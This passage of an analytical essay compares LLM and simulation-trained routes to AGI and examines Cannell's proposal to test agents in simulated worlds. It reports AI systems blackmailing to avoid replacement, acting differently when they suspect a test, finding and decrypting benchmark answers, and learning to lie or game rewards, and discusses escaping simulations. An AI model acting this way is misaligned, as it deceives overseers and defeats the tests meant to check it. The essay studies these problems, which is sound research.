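METR's tasks mostly have answers that a program can check, and models do worse on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at evaluation design, where METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier clearly below it.

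OpenAI's figures on its own research show a similar gap. Its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, or running a trained model (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on real research, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

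The gap looks even larger at 80% success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimated that METR's trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes inside the two companies. Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from another measure of ability. It is not a METR result, and METR's own 27 hours is for 50% success. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Some of the employees' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

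A one-year horizon on METR's tasks in 2028 wouldn't mean that a company could hand a model a year of ordinary work, because real work includes unclear instructions and mistakes that nobody notices for months. METR's tasks also test models that have finished training, so they don't show whether a model can learn a job over several years, which Sutton thinks LLMs can't do. Because the tasks are mostly software, they provide very little evidence about the physical skills that the simulation route is supposed to produce first.

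### What the forecasters mean by AGI

These are some of the dates that people involved in the debate have given, along with what each of them was predicting:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to exist | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sutton | 2015 | Artificial minds that rival people's in skill and generality | 25% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 |
| Cannell | 2022 | A brain-like learner at human level | Most likely this decade |
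| LeCun | October 2024 | Human-level AI that understands the physical world, remembers, reasons and plans | Several years, if not a decade |
| Hassabis | March 2025 | AI with all the mental abilities of the human brain | Five to ten years |

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses the brain as the standard for AGI because it is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible. Fortune (2025) reported his forecast that AGI was five to ten years away. By February 2026 he was suggesting that it might arrive within five, according to Machine Heart's *DeepMind Report Maps Four Paths from AGI to Superintelligence (ASI)*. The early end of his range has barely moved, from 2030 to no later than 2031, but he seems to have dropped the late end, which was 2035.

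DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has long given 2028 as his median forecast for AGI. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he applied that date to "minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks that people typically can, and expected full AGI within a decade.

Silver and Sutton give no date for AGI in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Byrnes treats the date as very uncertain, because he expects AGI to need an idea that nobody has had yet. By AGI he means AI that can work out whole new fields for itself, as people did when they invented science, and he doesn't think LLMs will be able to do this. In his 2025 essay "Foom & Doom", he predicted that once the new approach began to work, it might take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. On this view, the trend in METR's graph is little evidence of when AGI will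 arrive.

The shortest forecasts come from people who study the integration route. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They mean a system that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

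Their forecast changed quickly. In August, the team member with the shortest timelines had given a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. The forecast changed mainly because of a METR report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The forecasters' own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Because that probability was so low, the model's forecast for 2027 may also be wrong, in either direction.

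Several of these forecasts could come true together. Suppose in 2028 an LLM can do any office job but can't load a dishwasher or keep learning for years without forgetting. Lifland and colleagues would have been roughly right, and Legg might call it minimal AGI. LeCun and Sutton could point out that it still lacked what they were predicting. None of the dates in the table has passed, so it's too early to score the forecasts. But LLMs have advanced much faster than Cannell's doubts about transformers suggested, while no agent raised without human data has come close to general intelligence.

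### LLMs working on the other route

Faster progress on the integration route might also speed up the simulation route, because LLMs now do some AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The evaluators tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

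In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern". It can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Much of the work on the simulation route would suit such an intern. LLMs could write games and physics engines, fix the bugs that agents exploit, and test hundreds of variations on a learning algorithm. DeepMind already uses Gemini to set SIMA 2's tasks.

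Training time would limit the benefit. Suppose a team spends half its time writing code and half waiting for agents to grow up in their simulations. If LLMs make the coding ten times faster, the whole project speeds up by much less:

1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5) = 1.8 times

LLM research has similar bottlenecks. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, says in Patel's discussion that a model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times as productive. The bottlenecks may slow the simulation route more, because researchers have to wait longer for results from an agent that needs a long upbringing. But simulations without people in them can run faster than real time, and a team can run many at once.

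Deciding what to simulate is harder to automate, because researchers still can't predict which worlds will produce a general learner. Designing such a world is much like designing an evaluation, and METR's staff found nothing useful in the models' work on that task. As models improve at that kind of judgement, they should become more useful to Silver and Cannell.

The third guest in Patel's discussion, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten, asks how far transformers trained with RL are from the best learner that could run on a chip. If they are far from it, automated researchers might find a better one, perhaps something like the brain-like learner that Cannell and Byrnes expect. LLMs would then have sped up the simulation route without becoming the kind of AGI its supporters want. If transformers are already close to the best learner, those researchers would have little reason to raise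 an agent from scratch.

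## Whether an AI can be tested safely inside a simulation

Even if language models are the faster way to AGI, safety could be a reason to raise an agent from scratch. Developers want to know how an agent will treat people once it is powerful, but an agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Agents in a simbox grow up in a simulated world without computers, and their judges never appear in it. Cannell argues that such agents have no reason to fake good behaviour. He thinks it would be profoundly unwise to test a powerful AGI in the real world.

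Cannell had proposed an earlier version of the plan in 2010, in *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*. He wrote that fantasy worlds would work as long as they could include whatever science and technology the AIs were supposed to work on. By 2022, his plan excluded modern science. He thought an AGI that had read the internet might persuade people to let it out of a simulation, and that knowing about simulations would invalidate the test even if it didn't escape.

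### Judges the agents never meet

Cannell defines alignment as the degree to which one agent steers the world where other agents would steer it if they could. He gives no exact formula, but suggests something like a weighted sum of dot products:

A₁ = w₂(u₁ · u₂) + w₃(u₁ · u₃) + …

Here u₁ lists how much the first agent values each possible outcome, u₂ and u₃ are the other agents' lists, and each weight w sets how much the corresponding agent counts. Suppose a villager values sharing the grain at +2 and hoarding it at −2. An agent that values them at +1 and −1 scores (1 × 2) + (−1 × −2) = 4, while an agent that values them at −1 and +1 scores −4.

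Nobody can simply read these lists out of an agent's head, so the scoring relies mostly on what agents do:

1. The world's designers steer agents into situations where one agent's choice matters a great deal to the others, such as a famine in which one of them controls the grain.
2. Randomly chosen panels of people watch and score the agent's conduct.
3. Developers combine the scores and put them on a common scale.
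4. They train narrow AI models to predict the panels' ratings, so that they can score far more behaviour than people have time to watch.

Information normally travels only out of the simulation. The agents never see their scores and don't learn from them, so an individual agent can't learn to please the judges. But developers use the scores to choose between designs. After enough rounds, they could end up with a design that is good at looking kind, even though no agent tried to deceive anyone. New judges and unfamiliar situations would reduce this risk.

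How much knowledge may leave the simulation with an agent depends on how useful and how dangerous it is. For most agents, Cannell would let out only the score, or nothing. He would transfer a whole mind only if its strategic value justified the risk. The judges can also search an agent's thoughts and memories, though he accepts that checking every important decision this way may take too many resources.

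His agents are meant to grow out of their early selfishness, so one that scores badly when young may still turn out well. Developers would have to test each design at many ages and sizes to learn how altruism changes as the agents grow.

### The final choice

Good behaviour in a simulated village is weak evidence that an agent is altruistic, because a selfish agent also needs its neighbours. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes suggests that 1,000 different reward functions could produce agents with 1,000 wildly different desires, and that these agents might still act alike for a while. Their differences should show most clearly once an agent no longer needs anyone else.

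Cannell's most advanced simboxes are therefore built around a story in which someone comes of age, acquires great magical powers and defeats all rivals. The winner must then choose one of two endings:

- It brings all the other agents back to life and empowers them permanently, but dies itself.
- It keeps power over the world permanently, but the other agents die and never come back.

The test is meant to resemble the choice a real AGI might face between its own power and ours, and an agent doesn't fail it just by conquering the simulated world. In *Blog post review* (2022), the blogger Peter McCluskey wrote that a good simbox would show whether an AGI helps others or conquers the world. Cannell replied that a fully aligned agent might do both, to stop an unaligned one from winning, and that the real test is what it does afterward.

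The losing agents can also judge the winners. Developers would run several worlds in parallel, take out every agent except the winners at the end, including those that had died, and ask each which winner's world it would like to return to. Cannell compares this to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a rule from economics that measures how much one participant's choices help or harm everyone else. The agents' answers would also show whether a well-meaning winner had understood what the others wanted. But the losers would have to learn that there was more than one world, so developers couldn't use them as unknowing subjects again.

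One good ending would prove very little. If a design turned selfish 1% of the time, it would still pass 300 independent tests in a row with a probability of about 5%:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Developers would therefore need about 300 endings without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%, and each ending requires a whole simulated history. Copies of one mind wouldn't count as independent tests, yet Cannell suggests running copies in 100 worlds at once to save computer memory. The copies would pool what they learned, and he thinks memories leaking between them might feel like dreams. Developers would have to make sure that no memory of a copy's final choice leaked to an agent that hadn't yet faced its own.

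### Gods, magic and the idea of a test

Cannell isn't very worried that his agents will discover the computer they run on. They would have no words for computation or simulation, and their senses would fit their own world. He thinks an agent raised in a cartoon would find our world as hard to accept as we would find a world with four spatial dimensions.

Sceptics of simulated testing have pointed out that a suspicious AI could check whether it is in a simulation. It could try to factor an enormous number with the computing power it seems to have, then use the answer in later plans and see whether anything goes wrong. Cannell's worlds would make that difficult, because minds there aren't made of matter and the physics doesn't allow computers.

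Cannell considers religion the bigger problem. An agent that expects a reward in the afterlife for being kind has a selfish reason to be kind, so the judges can't tell whether it cares about anyone. Such an agent believes it is being tested, even if it has never heard of a computer. Because many human societies have arrived at this belief, Cannell remarks that our own world seems poorly designed if it is a simbox.

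He would give the agents a culture with no divine judgement, or one whose gods judge by something unrelated to altruism. The Aztecs, for example, reserved one paradise for people who had drowned, been struck by lightning or died of certain diseases. Confucianism and some Greek philosophy give him hope that a low-technology society can do without a belief in judgement after death. But he notes that Plato and the Gnostics had ideas loosely resembling the theory that we live in a simulation. Leaving out computers makes the agents less likely to think of a hidden observer, but they still could.

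McCluskey thought the concern about religion suggested that Cannell overestimates how closely AIs will resemble people. He also thought that the large populations in which Abrahamic religions develop would cost too much to simulate. Organised religions may need populations that large, but a small group can believe in watchful ancestors. Cannell says the earliest known religions typically included an afterlife with some kind of judgement.

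In the simulation, magic takes the place of technology. A spell that can destroy the world stands in for nuclear weapons, and resurrection for uploading a mind to a computer. Agents have a practical reason to work out the rules of magic, so it also tests their ability to invent things. Designers can make magic much quicker to master than real technology, which took people thousands of years.

### What language models already know about tests

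An LLM starts with most of the knowledge that a simbox is supposed to keep out. Its training text includes descriptions of AI laboratories, benchmarks and safety tests, and perhaps discussions of simboxes. Researchers have measured how well models use this knowledge to tell when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, which means it would rate a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real example 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human baseline was 92%. Models and people found tests easier to spot when the transcript showed an agent carrying out a task rather than an ordinary chat.

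Other experiments have linked models' behavior to whether they believe they are being tested. In its 2025 work on "agentic misalignment", Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where it read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, Anthropic instructed the model to consider first whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it concluded it was in a test.

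The researchers didn't choose which conclusion the model reached, so part of that difference may have another cause. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported stronger evidence later that year. They found that being aware of a test made models less likely to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and that being unaware made them more likely to.

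AI companies publish some of their own figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reported that the model mentioned the possibility of a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. That figure counts only what the model wrote down, so the model may have suspected a test more often. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising artificial situations, misbehaviour increased in some cases. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reported that Apollo had seen high levels of such remarks in early testing. Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

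The following month, Anthropic described a stranger case, from a run of Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. On two of the questions, after long and unsuccessful searches, the model guessed that it was in a benchmark, worked out which one, and found and decrypted the answers. This was rare, but it required the kind of knowledge that a simbox agent would lack. All these models have stronger successors, which may be better at recognising tests.

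One advantage of LLMs is that developers can test them in conditions very close to real use. A model that repairs software can work on real bugs in an ordinary code repository, and a test built from past work may be almost indistinguishable from a new job. Realistic tests are much harder to build for rare, dangerous situations. Nobody can give an LLM real control of a country to see what it does, and a model with knowledge of AI testing has good reason to doubt that a fictional scenario is real.

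A hybrid with a language model at its core has the same problem inside a simulated world. SIMA 2 would still know about computers if DeepMind put it in a medieval village. The world can also contain clues that it is simulated, because LLMs would run Cannell's simplest simbox and help write the larger ones. A blacksmith voiced by an LLM might compare someone's memory to a computer's. LLMs that played the adults in a simulated childhood could make the same kind of mistake every day.

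Developers could filter what these characters say, or train the models only on text written before computers existed, but old books still contain plenty about gods and judgement. Writing all the training text from scratch would take a lot of work. McCluskey wondered how much fiction people with a strong sense of security would have to write to give developers enough material for many rich worlds.

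### Realism against containment

McCluskey's main worry was that a more realistic simulated world makes a better test but also gives the agent more information about our world. He was fairly confident that researchers could stop an AGI from escaping if that was their top priority, and moderately worried about what would happen once they balanced that against other goals. He thought a sufficiently godlike AGI might find a way to manipulate the people who read its results but, like Cannell, he thought a simbox wouldn't have the computing power to support such a mind.

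McCluskey thought that a small simulated village would be enough to reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but that it would take a larger population to show how an agent treats outsiders. A world with few resources might make an agent less ambitious than it would be in the real world. But if resources seem unlimited, the agent may try to build a planet-sized computer and discover that it can't.

Cannell replied that testing altruism doesn't require more realism than developing intelligence does. He agreed that the test needs enough other agents of good enough quality, but said that large populations are easy to create when many agents share one set of weights. Games already fill huge landscapes with simple characters using little computation. McCluskey remained sceptical about the amount of computation needed, but conceded that he was confused about how much realism it takes to produce an altruistic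 agent.

Mind uploading shows the trade-off most clearly. McCluskey asked whether an AGI that had passed every simbox test would help him upload his mind in a way he wanted, without pressing him to accept a poor copy. Cannell agreed that this mattered, but said it would be difficult to model in a world whose physics doesn't support computers. The rule that keeps the agents ignorant also prevents developers from testing how they would handle one of the most important technologies. Developers could use magical resurrection to test whether an agent respects a refusal, but they couldn't easily use it to test whether the agent can tell a faithful digital copy from a convincing fake.

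Cannell argues that the procedure could be cheap. A developer who would have needed N training runs anyway needs N + 1, counting the final one outside the simbox. With ten runs, that adds 10%. But this assumes the developer would have raised agents in simulated worlds anyway, which an LLM company would not. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with 300 independent endings, unless developers can predict a large agent's behavior from much smaller, cheaper ones. McCluskey expected the approach to fail by default, either because it cost too much to compete or because developers released AGIs without enough testing.

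### From a primitive world to ours

One of Cannell's commenters strongly supported testing in sandboxes but worried that the same starting code could produce a kind agent inside a simbox and a dangerous one outside. Cannell agreed that testing isn't sufficient for safety. He compared simboxes to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Researchers could use ImageNet to identify the best vision system, but somebody still had to invent a good one.

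To address the difference between the simulated and real worlds, he proposes that agents meet many kinds of creature with many different values, so that a design could pass only if its agents learned to care about whoever was there. He thinks this care should carry over to people. He argues that a simulation of a nuclear weapon has to get the physics exactly right, whereas altruism would be recognisable in a universe with quite different physics.

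The commenter doubted that recognising other minds is so simple. People can get a strong impression of agency from a simple animatronic robot, and an AGI that devoted itself to empowering such robots would be making a mistake. Cannell regards people's sympathy for animals and imaginary creatures as a side effect of a very general capacity for altruism, which he admits may be too general. A simbox could include lifelike puppets to test whether an AGI mistakes them for agents, but designers can only include the confusing cases they think of.

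NitroGen's skills carried over only partly to a new game, which is some reason for caution. Altruism might transfer better, but nobody has raised a from-scratch agent general enough to find out. Byrnes's warning that crude drives can stop working in a new environment also applies. For example, an agent that had learned to help whoever thanked it would look altruistic in a village but could be easy to exploit on the internet.

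Before any agent could be useful in our world, it would have to learn our languages and science. One way to arrange this would be to educate an agent after it had passed the tests in simulation. It would then learn about computers, AI testing and presumably its own upbringing. The earlier results would still have some value, just as a person's generosity is better evidence of character if they didn't know anyone was watching. But the agent's values might change when it learned that its world was artificial and that people had arranged the deaths of its friends. Any later test would also have the same weakness as a test of an LLM, because the agent could recognize that it was being tested.

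Cannell's main plan is to train a new agent of the successful design outside the simbox in a final run. This agent wouldn't have to recover from discovering that its world was simulated, but it would never have taken the tests itself. Its good behaviour would depend on the design reliably producing altruists even when they grow up with the internet. Developers could partly check this by adding knowledge to the simulation in stages, for instance by raising one generation with printing and another with electricity, and watching whether test scores fall. But each stage would make the simulated world more like ours and the agents more likely to suspect that they are in a simulation.

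Silver's plans would make it harder to keep an AI unaware that it is in a simulation. A superlearner that rediscovered mathematics inside a simulation could well invent the theory of computation too, and then begin to wonder whether its own world is simulated. A simbox avoids this problem by limiting what agents can discover, but those limits would defeat the purpose of Silver's company.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting autonomously for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. They also suggest that learning from the physical world could limit how fast AI improves, because real experiments, such as drug trials, take time. But an agent in a fast simulation can gain years of experience in a day, so this limit applies only to knowledge that has to come from outside the simulation. Simulation offers a different protection, since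 mistakes made inside it needn't harm anyone outside.

McCluskey's doubts about Cannell's broader theory grew as he analysed it, but in a January 2024 review posted below *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, he still considered the simbox idea a valuable guide to testing AIs safely, even if the rest of the post turned out to be wrong. Developers could use parts of the idea without raising a human-level mind. For example, they could give small agents trained from scratch chances to help or exploit one another, then measure whether the kinder designs stay kind in a very different game.

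### What people would owe the agents

If the agents in a simbox can suffer, the tests could do great harm. The worlds are meant to be harsh, many agents would die, and at the end one of them must choose between giving up its own life and ending everyone else's. None of them could agree to take part, because the test works only if they don't know about it.

Cannell calls AGIs our "mind children" and proposes a version of the golden rule in which people should, other things being equal, treat simulated minds as they would want to be treated if they were simulated themselves. He weighs this against the danger of losing control to a selfish AGI, which he considers more urgent for now.

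He hopes developers could avoid some of the pain or fake it. Any agent with goals will prefer some outcomes to others, but he thinks human and animal suffering goes beyond this. His evidence is suicide, which an agent driven only by empowerment would never choose, since death leaves it with no influence. If he's right, developers may be able to build agents that try hard to avoid injury without experiencing anything like agony. Judges would then have to ask whether an agent that had never felt agony could recognise it in people.

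He also wants developers to save every agent of moral worth instead of deleting it, so that someone can bring it back later. In 2022 he estimated that storing a 10-terabyte mind would cost about $100 a year. He expected future hardware to run one on about 10 watts, or roughly $10 of electricity a year. At that price, running 100 billion minds, roughly the number of people who have ever lived, would cost $1 trillion a year. The world economy could afford that, but the agents would depend on somebody being willing to pay. Storing a mind also doesn't undo any suffering it experienced before it died.

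## Where each kind of system gets its goals, and whether its reasoning can be read

A simbox could show that an agent has bad goals, but developers would still need to know how to give it better ones. On the simulation route, an agent's goals develop from a reward function or built-in motive that programmers write before the agent has learned anything. An LLM system picks up most of its habits from human text and later training, then receives a goal in ordinary words. Which route is safer depends largely on how far developers can rely on both the stated goal and the reasoning the LLM system writes while it works.

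### The reward function nobody knows how to write

Byrnes studies what he calls brain-like AGI. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that the brain runs a kind of model-based RL that AI researchers have yet to invent. An agent of this kind has a world model and a critic, which learns to estimate how much reward each predicted future will bring. The agent chooses actions that the critic rates highly. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Byrnes thinks a mostly hardwired "steering subsystem" sets the brain's goals and rewards.

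In an AGI, programmers would have to write the steering part. Byrnes compares the reward function to a slot in the source code where they can put whatever they like, but they can't leave it empty. MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing agent, would produce random outputs forever if its reward were set to zero at every step, and it would never come to pursue justice on its own. Byrnes expects the wrong code to produce an AGI that is callously indifferent to human welfare, and he says nobody knows what the right code would be.

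In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence, 2026), Byrnes explains why he expects indifference. A system that can found a company and run it for years chooses actions it would almost never find at random. Byrnes sees only two explanations that work in practice. The system may imitate skilled people, or it may have preferences about the future and search for whatever actions fulfil them. He calls the second consequentialism, and RL agents and planners work this way. Their search isn't limited to methods the programmer would approve of, so an agent that wants a person to be happy might drug them by force.

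Punishing bad behaviour may not help. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that almost every reward function in the research literature would eventually produce an AI that pretends to cooperate. "Behaviorist" here means that the reward depends on what the agent does, regardless of what it is thinking. Suppose a successful lie gains the agent g, the programmers catch a lie with probability p, and they subtract P when they do:

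Expected reward from lying = g − pP

With g = 1, P = 10 and a 5% chance of detection, lying adds 0.5 to the agent's reward on average, so training makes lying more likely. The same is true whenever the chance of detection is below 10%. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers that threshold to 1%, but the agent can still gain reward by learning to judge which lies will go unnoticed.

*Reward Function Design* (2025) contrasts these rewards with rewards that depend on reading the agent's thoughts. The second kind could punish an intention to deceive even when the deception would succeed, but only if developers can find that intention in the network. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* says nobody has a good solution yet.

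Humans show why Byrnes's argument needs the qualifier "by default". On his account, the brain learns by RL, yet most people aren't ruthless, because evolution gave them social instincts. People also have a mixture of goals, and he doesn't think a capable AGI must care only about future outcomes. His argument is a good reason to expect trouble from a powerful RL agent with a carelessly written reward, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to write a better one.

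### Cannell's way of filling the slot

Cannell would give his agent two motives in succession. It would first seek its own empowerment, roughly its influence over what happens next, and later serve other agents. The difficulty is connecting the second motive to the agent's knowledge of what others want. An agent raised among others will learn what they want because it needs to predict them. But programmers write the reward function before this learning happens, when they can't know which of the agent's billions of neurons will represent those wants.

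Cannell's solution is "correlation-guided proxy matching", which he thinks evolution already uses. It would work roughly like this:

1. Programmers build in a crude detector, the proxy, for something like another agent's wellbeing.
2. The agent pursues its own empowerment, and its world model gradually learns about other agents and what they want.
3. At a suitable stage of development, the system compares the proxy's activity with that of the learned circuits and finds the circuit that matches it best.
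4. It connects this circuit to the agent's utility function, the part that scores possible futures. As the circuit improves with learning, so does the agent's grasp of what others want.
5. Control passes gradually from the agent's own empowerment to the interests of others.

Cannell gives no formula, but a simple version of the last step would be:

U = (1 − λ) · E + λ · Σ wⱼVⱼ

Here E is the agent's own empowerment, Vⱼ is how well it expects agent j to fare, wⱼ is the weight it gives agent j, and λ rises from 0 to 1 as the agent grows up.

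His example of a proxy is a baby's face detector, which responds to a pattern little more detailed than a smiley face. As long as it responds to real faces more than to anything else the baby sees, it can locate the much better face detector that the cortex later learns. Matching can fail, as in imprinting, where a gosling that sees a person at the critical time may follow the person instead of a goose.

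A similar failure could happen with altruism. Suppose the proxy for happiness detects smiles. In 100 encounters, it fires for 45 happy people and 5 unhappy people who are smiling politely, and it doesn't fire for 45 unhappy people and 5 happy people with straight faces. A learned circuit that represents happiness perfectly would match the proxy 90 times, but one that represents only smiling would match it all 100 times. The system would therefore connect the smiling circuit, and the adult agent would want people to smile.

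Using several different proxies, such as smiles, tone of voice and direction of gaze, would make this mistake less likely. Cannell also suggests a shortcut that was not available to evolution, in which developers raise some early agents, find the circuits that represent other agents' interests, and copy them into the next generation as proxies. These would be far better than a smile detector, but developers would have to identify the right circuit, and a circuit for smiles might look very similar.

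Timing is another risk, because an agent that becomes altruistic too soon may learn less and understand others poorly, but one that changes too late could become powerful while still selfish. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes calls proxy matching "very much on the right track" but expects human social instincts to involve perhaps 30 separate innate reactions, and guesses that Cannell expects about five. Cannell replied that working out, testing and improving them would be much of the research project.

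### Helping someone by giving them more options

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell argues that the agent can empower people without a detailed model of human values, since almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more options. A selfish AGI and an altruistic one would then differ mainly in whose empowerment they maximised. This similarity makes the altruistic design look achievable, but it also means that a single wrong connection could produce the selfish one.

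Researchers have tested the objective in small worlds. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper that didn't know what another agent, the leader, wanted. It maximised the number and variety of states the leader could reach:

Σ γᵗ C(sₜ)

C measures how much choice the leader has in state s at time t, and γ, a number below 1, gives later choice less weight. In one grid world, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that opened a door, and the helper learned to do so. In another, the apple lay at the end of a narrow tunnel. A helper with a short horizon blocked the leader, because entering the tunnel would reduce the leader's immediate options. A helper that looked far enough ahead got out of the way.

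*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a similar objective to a coding assistant. The assistant completes text for as long as it is predictable to an LLM, and leaves the real design decisions to the programmer. Systems built from language models can therefore have altruistic objectives too.

But helping one person can harm another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to worlds of this kind and trained an assistant to empower only its user. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. An office assistant might similarly disempower other staff by repeatedly booking all the best meeting rooms for one manager. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective that covers a whole population and shares power fairly among its members.

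Byrnes's more basic objection is that people want power partly to spend it on love, beauty and fun, while an AGI that cared only about their power would prefer them never to spend it. It might even change them so that they no longer wanted to. Cannell suggests asking the AGI to maximise human empowerment as of a fixed date, such as 2048, so that it would not care how people spend their power after that date. Byrnes agrees that this would remove the specific problem. Cannell would also have the agent learn people's short-term wishes directly, and define humanity conservatively enough to rule out changing people too much.

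None of these experiments tests the matching itself. Cannell points out that Franzmeyer and colleagues avoided the problem, because their helper had no complicated world model in which to find the leader. He offers no experiment in which an agent starts selfish, locates the right circuit and hands control to it.

### Goals written in English

In 2023 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents avoid much of this trouble. These agents reason with an LLM and keep their goals, beliefs and plans in ordinary text files.

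They compare this with an RL agent that was supposed to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it flipped the brick over instead of stacking it. Designers could give a language agent the instruction "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and its LLM wouldn't interpret that as flipping a brick.

RL agents can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Researchers trained agents to open chests in a world with many chests and few keys. When the agents moved to a world with many keys and few chests, they kept collecting keys they didn't need. A language agent knows that a key is only useful for opening something. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if a language agent did form a dangerous plan, people or simpler AI systems could read the plan and stop it.

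They conclude that language agents should lower the estimated risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AGI by about a factor of ten. Their starting point is a 2021 estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which rests on six propositions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use only the last four, because they want to know the risk once AGI exists. They multiply the four probabilities, each of which assumes that AGI exists and the earlier propositions are true. They give two examples of how the numbers might change:

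| Proposition | Carlsmith | Larger reduction | Smaller reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI that rarely seeks power is much harder to build than AGI without this safeguard | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| Their power-seeking grows until people permanently lose control | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
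| All four | about 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.019 |

The multiplication is right, but neither example gives a factor of ten. The larger reduction is 200-fold (10 × 2 × 10), and the smaller is a little over fivefold. Most of the change comes from the first and third rows, and the last row doesn't affect the ratio.

The third row depends on people being able to read the agent's plans. If reading them didn't help at all, the row's probability would stay at 0.4, and the overall risk would be 0.5% in the larger example and 3.7% in the smaller one. If readable plans helped but stating goals in words didn't, the overall risk would be 1% and 4.9%, respectively.

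The result also depends on developers building AGI as a language agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say they took this into account, but that is hard to reconcile with a 200-fold reduction. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that AGI is some other kind of system, with the risk of about 10% that Carlsmith's figures imply. That possibility alone adds a 1% risk, twenty times the total risk after a 200-fold reduction. Even if language agents were almost perfectly safe, a tenfold reduction would require about 90% confidence that AGI will be one.

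### Agents with parts that people can inspect

Some safety researchers want to design language agents from the start to be easy to inspect. In Eric Drexler's 2022 open agency model, different people or AI systems propose plans, choose between them, carry them out and evaluate the results. A company using this design for purchasing might have one model suggest suppliers, another check the contracts, and a third make payments only after a manager approves them.

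Developers could also keep the agent's memory in a database, which people can read and correct much more easily than they can find a fact in a network's weights. They could limit what each model knows, how long it runs and which tools it can use. An agent that keeps no notes between tasks would find it harder to pursue a secret plan over several months. Supporters hope many limited models working together could do what would otherwise take one extremely powerful model.

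The design slows the work, because each handover takes time and a person may have to approve it. It also can't divide up the reasoning inside each model. If the planner favors a supplier for a hidden reason, the other parts receive only the reason it writes down.

Developers have made language models much better at reasoning, and a single model in a simple loop now often does the planning, acting and checking. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had thought the safest path to AGI might be to give something like GPT-4 better memory and tools without making its reasoning much stronger. Today's models also train as agents, so they have plenty of opportunity to learn that their answers control an agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had assumed that the LLM inside an agent wouldn't know this.

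### What reinforcement learning puts back

Their argument also relied on the LLM having learned mainly from human text. Byrnes gives a similar reason for thinking that current LLMs aren't ruthless: they imitate people, most of whom aren't either. But developers now use a great deal of RL to improve LLMs' reasoning. In the simplest version, the training algorithm maximises the expected reward for the final answer:

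E[R(answer)]

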